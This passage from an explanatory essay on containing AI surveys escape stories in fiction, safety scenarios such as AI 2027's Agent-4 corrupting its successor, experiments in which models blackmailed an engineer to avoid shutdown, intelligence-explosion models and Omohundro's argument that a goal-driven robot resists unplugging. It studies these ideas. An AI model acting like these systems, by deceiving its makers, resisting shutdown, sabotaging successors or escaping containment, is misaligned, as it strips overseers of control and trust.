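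One ship escapes from the laboratory, and the Blight goes on to take over whole civilisations. A countermeasure carried on that ship finally stops it by extending the region of slower thought outward until it covers the Blight, which cannot function there. This also strands or destroys a vast number of other civilisations. Vinge rejected confinement in his paper a year later, and in the novel it succeeds only because the countermeasure changes physics across part of the galaxy.

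### Giving the machine legal limits and police

Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) is set in a society that already has powerful AI systems and where the law limits how intelligent each one may become. An agency called the Turing police enforces these limits, and builders put physical restraints into each system so that the authorities can destroy it if it tries to improve itself. These restraints are a version of Barrett and Baum's takeoff limits.

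Wintermute, an AI that belongs to a rich family, wants to join with another of the family's systems, Neuromancer. It cannot remove its own restraints, so it hires people to remove them. It recruits a hacker named Case through a damaged former soldier, and it controls what each member of the team knows. The Turing police work out what Case is doing and arrest him, but Wintermute kills the officers and the job continues. At the end, a person still has to say a password, and the team gets the woman who knows it to say it.

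Wintermute never gets past its restraints by itself, as their builders intended. The restraints fail because the authorities assumed that people would not help an AI exceed its limits, or that the police would catch anyone who did. Wintermute has money and can offer Case the treatment he needs to work again, and Case has no particular loyalty to the law. The family that owns Wintermute is even less reliable. One of its members built into Wintermute the compulsion to free itself and merge, so its owners had undermined the restraints from the beginning, which a licensing scheme that checks only the machine would have missed.

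In *Body, Mind, Soul-The 'Cyborg Effect'*, a thesis on artificial intelligence in science fiction, Lucas (2002) reads *Neuromancer* and similar stories as expressing worry that human intelligence may not be unique. Gibson's police, who already live with intelligent machines, have the more practical concern of stopping one from becoming far more intelligent than its regulators.

After the two systems merge, they spread throughout the worldwide computer network. The merged AI does not attack anyone, and Case goes back to work. When he asks what has changed, it tells him that not much has, and it seems more interested in another mind of its kind that it has detected near a distant star. In the sequel *Count Zero* (1986), as the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes, AIs appear in the network as the gods and demons of the Voodoo pantheon. People and machines coexist, but people no longer have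 much say in how they do so.

### Using a person to test the machine

In Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014), Nathan, who owns a search-engine company, has built a humanlike robot called Ava and keeps her in locked rooms at his remote house. He invites Caleb, a young programmer from the company, to spend a week interviewing her through a glass wall. Caleb believes he is there to judge whether Ava is conscious, but Nathan is testing whether she can get Caleb to help her escape. Nathan chose him because Caleb is lonely and likely to sympathise.

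This is worth measuring because a machine that can win over its tester can probably win over other people too. The AI-box experiment, in which a person plays a boxed AI and tries to talk a gatekeeper into releasing it, tests a similar ability. But Nathan uses a real machine, and he gives Caleb enough freedom to affect the house's security. He thinks this is safe because he is watching them both and can step in before anything happens.

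Ava tells Caleb, correctly, that Nathan is lying to him. Caleb then sees how Nathan treated earlier robots and decides to let her out. Nathan discovers the plan and tells Caleb that the test is over and Ava has passed. But Caleb had guessed that Nathan might be listening and had already changed the security system, a day earlier than he had said he would. Ava leaves her rooms, kills Nathan with another robot's help, locks Caleb in and escapes.

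Nathan's locks hold until a person alters them. His main mistake is to treat Caleb as part of the experiment while trusting him to act as expected. He also has nobody outside the house who knows about the test and could intervene, because he values secrecy as much as the planners of Janus do. A second observer with separate controls might have saved him, though Ava could have tried to persuade that observer too.

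### Trapping a system that is already loose

In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), an AI called the Entity has already spread through the world's networks and is taking control of nuclear arsenals. The heroes cannot remove it from every computer, so they set a trap. The Entity plans to survive the nuclear war it is about to start by retreating into a protected data vault in South Africa. The heroes disrupt it with malicious software, lure it onto a small storage device at the vault, and pull the device out at exactly the right moment.

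The trap works because the Entity, like P-1, wants a single fortified home, and because it leaves no working copy elsewhere. The film gives little reason to believe that no other copy exists, and the heroes' evidence is hardly better than Burgess's was when he believed P-1 was gone.

### How the safeguards compare

| Story | Safeguard | What it assumes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Destination: Void* | Building the machine on a distant spaceship | The machine cannot reach across great distances | It can, and it demands worship |
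| *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* | Provoking the machine on a space station, with a staged shutdown | Planners can foresee its defences | The shutdown fails, but the machine makes peace |
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Studying an archive on a closed network | Information is harmless until people choose to use it | The Blight escapes, and a change in physics stops it |
| *Neuromancer* | Legal limits, built-in restraints and police | Nobody will help the machine, or police will stop them in time | The machine goes free and mostly ignores people |
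| *Ex Machina* | Locked rooms and supervised interviews | The owner can control the tester | The machine kills its owner and leaves |
| *The Final Reckoning* | Luring the machine into one storage device | No working copy remains elsewhere | The trap succeeds |

*The Final Reckoning* is the only one of the six in which a human plan for containment succeeds. Containment also eventually succeeds in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, but through an ancient device that the researchers neither designed nor understood, and that does enormous harm. *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* and *Neuromancer* end in coexistence, which is warm in Hogan's novel and rather cool in Gibson's. In both, the machine sets the terms after people have lost the power to stop it, so the peace lasts only as long as the machine wants it to.

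## How do safety writers use stories, and do the stories mislead?

As a novelist, Hogan could let Spartacus make peace. People who write about AI safety also tell stories, but usually to argue that some precaution would protect people less than expected. Five well-known examples appeared between 2008 and 2025, each about a different weakness.

### Stories written to make an argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote about limiting what a boxed system can learn. His story *That Alien Message* (2008) puts humanity in the position of the boxed system. The stars begin to flicker about once a second, and each flicker carries one bit. The message stops after a month and a half, at half a megabyte, and the next instalment arrives ten years later. The people in this world have an average IQ of 140, and they spend decades working out the physics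 of the universe the message depicts. They conclude that they are living in a simulation run by rather unintelligent aliens. They pretend to be stupid, win the aliens' trust and escape, in a process that takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens.

Yudkowsky was answering people who told him that a finite amount of data can reveal only so much. He agrees that there is a limit, since each additional bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But even within that limit, twenty bits could in principle single out one possibility among a million. Limiting a system's information, which Bostrom counts as stunting, may therefore protect people less than it seems to.

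The story gives the prisoners enormous advantages, though. They think about sixty billion times faster than their jailers, whereas Vinge imagined a ratio of a million. They stick to one plan for half a billion years, and the aliens want to talk to them. They guess the aliens' psychology largely from physics and evolutionary theory, although very different minds might evolve under the same physical laws. Yudkowsky's limit describes an ideal reasoner with infinite computing power, so a real machine might fall far short of it.

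The physicist Max Tegmark opened his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story in which an AI stays contained. A secretive group called the Omega Team builds the AI, named Prometheus, keeps it off the internet and sells what it produces. The team prefers selling films to selling computer games because a game is software, which Prometheus might use to escape. The containment protects the team from Prometheus, but it doesn't stop the team from using the money and influence it gains to take over the world. The plot depends on the team staying united and on outsiders not realising where the products come from.

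Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, wrote *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) to help readers imagine a very sudden rise in AI ability that involved "only known sorts of NN & scaling effects" (NN stands for neural network). The trouble starts when a peer reviewer asks a researcher at a company called MoogleBook for error bars on an automated search for better programs. Nobody has prepared a container for a superintelligence, because nobody is trying to build one. The resulting program considers that it might be the kind of AI that would get an almost unlimited reward for taking over the world, and even a tiny chance of such a reward outweighs everything else. The plot depends on one program being far more capable than its predecessors. If ability had risen gradually, slightly weaker programs would presumably have tried the same thing and failed, warning people.

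Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it hands more and more of its research to its own AI systems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* summarises the worldview behind the scenario as one in which automating AI research leads to a surge in AI capabilities and so to a range of risks to humanity. OpenBrain has a system called Agent-4 design its successor, and Agent-4 tries to make the successor serve Agent-4. It can do this without breaking out, because OpenBrain has given it the job and intends to rely on the result. The scenario assumes that Agent-4 has acquired goals nobody intended and can hide them from supervisors who no longer fully understand its work. In one ending OpenBrain keeps racing its rivals, and in the other it slows down.

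Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also put a scenario in the middle of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company trains an AI called Sable, which does much of its thinking in a form that people can't read. Sable develops preferences that its makers neither wanted nor noticed and escapes their control, and in the end everyone dies. The scenario concerns testing and monitoring before release, which would have to reveal what Sable wants while Sable has reason to conceal it. Babcock and colleagues described the same difficulty.

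### The case against arguing from stories

Seven months before he published his story about the aliens, Yudkowsky had warned against using fiction as evidence. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complains that more than half the time he brings up advanced AI, people first compare it to the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. A summary posted by MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence* explains the fallacy as a sampling error. Writers invent and select events to make good fiction, so those events don't represent the real world.

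A novel or film in which a guard notices something odd and turns off the computer would be hard to sell. Fictional machines often escape because escape makes a good plot, so their high escape rate is almost no evidence of how often a real container would fail.

A detailed story also tends to seem more likely than it is. If a scenario has three steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance of happening once the previous ones have, the chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. Each further step lowers that chance, but it may also make the story easier to picture and so more convincing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1983 with professional forecasters. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance of both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and gave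 a higher figure, although the combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study how people imagine AI, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019). They found four hopes, each paired with a fear. For example, the hope that AI will give its owners power over others is paired with the fear that it will rise against its owners. Which of the two people expect depends on whether they think they will stay in control. Cave and Dihal argue that these ideas may have little to do with the real technology but can still affect how people develop and regulate it. Familiar stories could lead a government to prepare for a robot uprising and neglect a case like the Omega Team's, in which the machine obeys its owners.

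These objections are convincing against anyone who treats a story as evidence that something will happen, but the arithmetic weakens a conclusion only if that conclusion depends on every step. If there were three independent routes to the same disaster, each with a 34 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 70 per cent. The details of the aliens' signals make Yudkowsky's story less probable but don't affect his point about information. Yudkowsky and Soares defend their scenario similarly by comparing it to chess, where an amateur will almost certainly lose to a strong program, though nobody can predict the moves.

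But all the escape routes in these stories, except Tegmark's, assume a system that has purposes of its own and pursues them against its makers' wishes. If that assumption is wrong, all four fail, and so would any new route that relies on it.

### Grading a scenario

A writer who has to say what happens each month can't easily leave out an awkward step, and readers can identify the step they doubt. A scenario with dates and figures can also be proved wrong by events. Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. Scott Alexander, who helped write the new one, says in his blog post *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who didn't check the date might have taken the 2021 scenario for a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years.

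In February 2026, Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the newer scenario in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each quantitative prediction, they estimated how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario. Overall, progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The average across individual predictions was 75 per cent, but seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, and they didn't want that subject to dominate the result.

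In the scenario, the best AI system scored 85 per cent on a well-known set of programming problems by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the rise from fully automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 under the graders' own model.

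The AI Futures Project also found that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025. The story's whole plot depends on that speed-up. A trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, had since found that programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. When a reader objected that estimates of the speed-up were very uncertain, the AI Futures Project replied that it also wished it had better ones.

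Most of the qualitative predictions in *AI 2027* were on pace, though some were easy because they were already true when the scenario came out. One exception was the leading company's advantage over its rivals, which the scenario put at three to nine months and the graders now put at zero to two. A company that stopped to contain a suspicious system would therefore have less time than in the scenario before a rival overtook it.

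The authors graded their own work, although they published a spreadsheet that others can check. A bigger limitation is that the predictions about containment cannot be tested yet, because Agent-4's betrayal comes later in the story. An accurate revenue forecast is very weak evidence about whether a system would deceive its makers, so the grading has so far tested the scenario's timetable much more than its account of how people lose control.

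### Do models learn to misbehave from stories about AI?

Language models learn from text that includes novels about rebellious computers and safety researchers' warnings. The researcher Alex Turner coined the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the possibility that a model behaves badly because its training text leads it to predict that AI systems will.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published evidence in 2025 that text can change how a model interprets its own behaviour. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the researchers found that reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly, could lead to wider misbehaviour. Training on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and being bad eliminated this wider misbehaviour. The summary also reports Evan Hubinger's worry that the problem may grow when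 models begin to think of themselves as superhuman, because writing about superhuman AI is much more negative.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most of the material about AI filtered out. The last two learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well. Each model then chose between a good action and a bad one in thousands of questions, including one based on Agent-4's plan for its successor in *AI 2027*.

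| Training text | Bad choices on questions that the added documents covered | Bad choices on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so the rise from 45 to 51 is weak evidence that the bad documents taught the model to prefer bad actions. A version given them only at the very end of this training chose badly 73.5 per cent of the time, which is stronger evidence. The good documents had a large effect that survived further training in how to be a helpful assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

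The experiment doesn't show that science fiction is to blame, because the filter also removed safety research and other discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues also tried public-domain novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but these improved the model's choices much less than the artificial documents did. They suggest this is because most of a novel is about other things, while the artificial documents closely resembled the test questions. They also warn that multiple-choice answers show a tendency, not what a model would do with real tools.

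OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests the same documents on a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. One version was trained on 230,000 of the good documents, another on the same number of bad ones, and a third on neither. All three were then trained in mathematics, programming and reasoning, but not in safety. On the multiple-choice questions they ranked in the expected order, with smaller differences than in the earlier test. In conversation, the versions trained on good and bad documents behaved about equally well, and no worse than the third. In tests where the model acted as an agent, using tools to carry out a task, the researchers found no significant difference on average.

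OpenAI's researchers suspect that reading anything about the subject made the model more attentive to it. They call the results preliminary, and different documents, or introducing them earlier in training, might have worked better. But of the two experiments, theirs is closer to how companies build current models, and it gives little support to the fear that stories of bad AI produce bad agents.

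Anthropic's researchers put more of the blame on fiction. In tests in 2025, Claude and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that Claude's safety training had covered conversation but not the use of tools. They think Claude treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had read about AI, "most likely" in science fiction. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

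The researchers then trained models on new stories about AI systems that behave admirably, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. This is good evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about where the bad behaviour came from, because the researchers didn't train a comparison model without science fiction. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), leaves out that uncertainty.

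It's unclear why stories helped Claude so much more than they helped the small models. Anthropic's stories often narrated the character's reasons and feelings, which may have made them more instructive, but Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features matter. Better training hasn't removed the wider problem either. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) reported four other failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

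Removing every fictional rogue computer might not be enough, because models also pick up behaviour from human characters. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which a user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. When trained on only the harmless stories, the model gave harmful advice in 0.9 per cent of conversations with rude users.

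In further experiments the model took on more from helpful characters than from dismissive ones, apparently because the helpful characters were more like the model. If this holds for ordinary fiction, a courteous adviser who turns on people could influence a model more than an openly hostile machine. But the researchers retrained a finished model on very short artificial stories, so a few such characters among billions of pages of training text may have a much smaller effect.

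Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, so their results give safety writers little reason to stop describing how containment might fail. They see a stronger case for filtering out detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, since these could help the model tell when it is being monitored.

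## Could a system improve itself faster than people can respond?

To keep a self-improving system contained, people have to notice that it has become more capable, decide what to do and do it. Suppose a laboratory needs three months for this. If the system's ability doubles every year, it will be about 19 per cent more capable by the time the new precautions are ready, and a careful laboratory can allow for that. If its ability doubles every month, it will be eight times as capable, and the staff will have designed their precautions for a much weaker system.

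The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that faster progress would outpace safety research and public debate. Each new model would also be a bigger jump from the last, so people would have less chance to learn from the harm that moderately capable systems do. These problems don't require an intelligence explosion. If AI made research ten times faster, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

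### A simple model

Many writers on the subject start from an equation like this one:

dI/dt = k·I^p

In the equation dI/dt = kI^p, I is the system's capability, dI/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent p describes how much a gain in capability speeds up further gains. Doubling I multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^p, which is about 1.4 if p is 0.5, 2 if p is 1, and about 2.8 if p is 1.5.

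With I = 1 at the start and k = 1 per year, capability after t years is (1 + t/2)² for p = 0.5, e^t for p = 1, and 1/(1 − t/2)² for p = 1.5.

| | 6 months | 1 year | 1.9 years | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| p = 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| p = 1.5 | 1.8 | 4 | 400 | no finite value |

The three systems are hard to tell apart after six months, especially since nobody can measure capability very precisely, but after two years their capabilities differ greatly.

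With p = 1.5, capability takes seven months to double at the start. After about fourteen months, when it has reached 5.5, it doubles in three months, and each later doubling is quicker. The laboratory that needs three months to respond therefore falls behind about ten months before the curve becomes vertical at two years.

p depends on two opposing effects. A better system does more research, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Ord shows how some economists combine the two. They take I to be the efficiency of an AI system that can do research as well as a person, so doubling I lets a company run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips. Twice as many researchers produce somewhat less than twice as much because they duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number multiplies output by 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. β measures how quickly new ideas become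 harder to find. Then p = 1 + λ − β, and growth is explosive if λ is greater than β. If λ were 0.7, a β of 0.4 would make p equal 1.3, while a β of 0.9 would make it 0.8.

The value of p also depends on the scale used to measure I. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The same progress therefore gives p = 0 if I is the Elo rating and p = 1 if I is the odds of winning, so a claim about p means little without a definition of I.

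### Why the curve cannot become vertical

The equation assumes that each gain helps with the next one immediately. In practice, a company has to design a new model, train it, test it and put it to work. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time". If this time can't fall below some minimum, even a minute, only a limited number of generations fit into two years. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so capability stays finite.

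A system's speed can become infinite in a finite time only if the time between generations shrinks towards zero. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI systems design faster chips, and every doubling of chip speed also doubles the speed of the designers. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. But somebody has to manufacture each generation of chips, and the series would soon require a new generation every second.

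Growth would also run into limits on hardware, energy and training data. (A few measures can reach infinity harmlessly, such as the average time between a system's mistakes, which is infinite if the system is fully reliable at a set of tasks.) Ord thinks a plausible explosion would begin at the human pace, speed up as AI took over the research, settle into much faster exponential growth once generation times could fall no further, and then level off.

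The argument about infinity is less reassuring than it sounds, because it does not show that growth will slow down before it outruns people's ability to respond.

### The dispute over takeoff

Writers call the rise from roughly human ability to superintelligence a "takeoff". In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom analyses its speed as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort grows in proportion to the system's capability and recalcitrance stays constant, capability grows exponentially. Growth is slower than that if the work gets harder as the system improves, and faster if it gets easier. Bostrom expected the system itself to supply most of the effort beyond a certain point, and he thought that a takeoff, if one happened, would probably be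 explosive. The philosopher David Thorstad lists Bostrom, Chalmers and Good among the idea's prominent defenders, and says that a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers endorse it.

Bostrom's fraction doesn't specify whose effort to count. In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought one project with the right insights could build a system that improved itself until it far surpassed the rest of the world, perhaps very quickly. Hanson thought ability comes from a huge stock of tools and knowledge that many organisations build up and trade. He accepted that AI could greatly speed up economic growth, but expected the growth to be spread widely enough that no single system would far surpass the rest of the world.

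If Yudkowsky is right, whoever runs that one project needs to have reliable containment in place before takeoff, because nobody outside will be able to help afterwards. On Hanson's view, other people would have systems of similar ability and could use them against one that misbehaved, much like the "AI enforcement" in Barrett and Baum's model.

*Foom & Doom 1* is a more recent defence of a sudden, local takeoff. It argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has yet discovered, and offers the human brain as proof that such a core can exist. On this view, the breakthrough would come from a new kind of AI, so steady progress in today's language models would give little reason to expect a gradual takeoff.

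The AI researcher François Chollet rejected the idea in a 2017 essay, "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion", whose main points Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet argues that intelligence is always adapted to a situation, that people's surroundings limit them more than their brains do, and that most human intelligence resides in civilisation rather than in individual brains. In a later interview, AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but says it typically doesn't explode, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

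Chollet had mocked believers for treating intelligence as an almost supernatural power. Yudkowsky answered, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), that this described well how a human would look to a chimpanzee. He also pointed out that programs had recently become very good at Go very fast without redesigning themselves. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected to another part of Chollet's essay, which relied on a theorem that no method beats brute-force search on random problems. He called the theorem trivial, and the problems people want solved are hardly random.

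Chollet's point about bottlenecks still holds after these replies, but it doesn't establish how tight the bottlenecks are. His point about surroundings also seems weaker for AI research than for most human work. The surroundings of an AI that does research are largely code and computers, and it can change at least the code.

### Could better software be enough?

New chip factories take years to build, so an intelligence explosion that needed them would give people time to respond. *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback through software, through chip technology and through chip production. Software has the shortest delays, and AI will probably automate it first. It is also the most worrying for containment, because a company could go through a software explosion on computers it already owned, and outsiders would see little of it.

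In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI systems did all the work of AI research. They look at how much past research effort has improved AI algorithms, and conclude that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In the simple model, this means p could be above 1 even with a fixed supply of chips. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and experiments use computing power, but they think there are possible ways around both obstacles. For instance, more efficient algorithms would make training runs and experiments quicker.

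In a second Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) treat the outcome as depending on how much automation initially speeds up research, how quickly returns diminish, and how far current software is from the limits of efficiency. A p above 1 is not enough to predict a catastrophe, because a system that starts close to those limits would soon run out of improvements.

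Economists have argued that limited computing power could slow self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. If researchers need experiments to find out which ideas work, a million artificial researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting to run them. Attempts to measure how far extra thinking can replace experiments have been inconclusive.

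They also show how progress could come in a spurt and then stop. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them, even making that process free would just halve the total cost. Progress would then stall until somebody improved the other process. Cunningham and colleagues note that many past improvements in algorithms have helped mainly with very large training runs. If that continues, a company that can't get more computing power will gain less and less from better algorithms.

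Finally, a system might improve rapidly at AI research without improving much at anything else. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) questions the common inference that automated AI research would soon lead to superintelligence in every field. Cunningham and colleagues likewise separate narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. They expect narrow progress to be fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Such narrowness would limit the system's effect on the world in many ways, but it would not be very safe, because the system would be good at programming and any box engineers build will consist partly of software.

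### The evidence up to November 2026

Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the feedback would have to be to sustain an acceleration with no growth in staff or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

- The return on research effort, which they put at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year.
- The gain in research effort from a one-point rise in capability, which is largely unknown.
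- The response of capability to more efficient algorithms, which they put at 6.5.

The product of 6.5 and the unknown quantity has to exceed 1, so the unknown quantity has to exceed about 0.15. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, is the measure of capability here, so each extra point on it would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

They estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that a later Claude model made them four times as productive. Sixteen successive gains of 9 per cent, one for each point, multiply to about four, but reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

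The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold. But they think the return is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Ord cautions that measurements over a short period can't show whether growth will explode, because that depends on whether the feedback strengthens or weakens at levels of capability nobody has reached.

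AI companies also publish figures, all self-reported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, though more code is not necessarily more progress. In September 2026 the company published an index in which Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Yet its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, reported no sustained twofold acceleration. Both findings can be true, because a company can hand over a quarter of its tasks to AI and still have to wait for the slowest of the others.

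OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for those that would take four to eight. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one. In September, the writer Ramez Naam had asked where the intelligence explosion was and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's later figures make his reading harder to maintain, but the agents still failed at more than half of these short tasks and are a long way from being able to run a laboratory.

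The best evidence so far comes from METR, an organisation outside the AI companies that had earlier found AI tools slowing programmers down. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, with access to confidential research and unreleased models, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, the models' benchmark results had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but warned that this figure was uncertain. It found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year.

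The estimate is rough, and the study covers only one company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speed-up, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a wider range of about 1.3 to 3 and notes that Anthropic redacted part of the report.

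Staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about twelve times as productive. If they were right, most of that gain did not show up in the finished models, as Chollet and the economists would predict. But the figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so the staff may have overestimated the gain.

Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. For that to happen, AI would have to take over work it can't yet do. METR found that human researchers were still in control, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord called an intelligence explosion credible but not probable.

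We cannot tell the value of p from METR's result, because a doubling of speed could mean that p is above 1, or that AI tools have raised k once and the effect will wear off. Still, the result shows that the feedback has become strong enough to matter. At twice the speed, a laboratory that used to have a year to prepare for the next level of capability has six months. That is uncomfortable, but it is still far from a system that changes beyond recognition during a test.

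### Self-improvement without a sealed machine

AI self-improvement today happens across a whole company. At Anthropic, agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, while people choose the goals and approve the results. The improvement then appears in a different model, which the company trains on a large cluster of computers. Discussions of boxing often picture a self-improving program alone instead, like Vinge's prisoner in a locked house.

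*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models an entire research system instead of a single agent. Its equations account for what share of each gain survives development, how much harder further gains become, and how long an improvement takes to increase the system's ability to do research. That delay makes the process harder to monitor, because a change in how a company does research may not show in its models until months later.

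Sandboxing one agent does not contain this process. Even if engineers restricted an agent to the code it was working on, that code could still make the next model more capable. They could stop the improvement by cutting the agents off from the research, but the company uses the agents to get that improvement. An agent with bad goals also might not need to leave its sandbox to do harm. Ord warns that one such system could corrupt all its successors, as Agent-4 tries to do in *AI 2027*.

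People have more chances to interrupt a process that runs through a whole company than a program that rewrites itself in a sealed machine. Staff can refuse to approve a change, postpone a training run or withhold computing power. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces code faster than Anthropic's staff can check it, so checking has become the bottleneck.

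That bottleneck gives people time to respond, but a company in a race will want to remove it. It could, for instance, let AI systems review one another's code, which would speed up research and leave fewer people who understood what had changed. Ord suggests requiring laboratories to report their generation times, so that outsiders could at least see the delay shrinking. At present they learn about it late. Between July and the publication of METR's report, Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models.

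## Why would a system try to leave or to resist being switched off?

A system that improves quickly can outgrow the precautions around it, but that matters much less if it has no reason to get past them. Vinge's prisoner wants to leave his house because he is a person, but an AI system might be indifferent to its surroundings and its own survival. The usual argument is that it would still try to escape, or at least to stay switched on, even if its makers gave it neither that wish nor a harmful goal.

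### A chess robot that resists being unplugged

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, his example is a robot that cares only about playing chess. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The robot chooses the actions that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. It can predict what those actions will do to itself as well as to the chessboard.
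3. If somebody unplugs it, it will play no more chess, which is a very bad outcome by its own standard.
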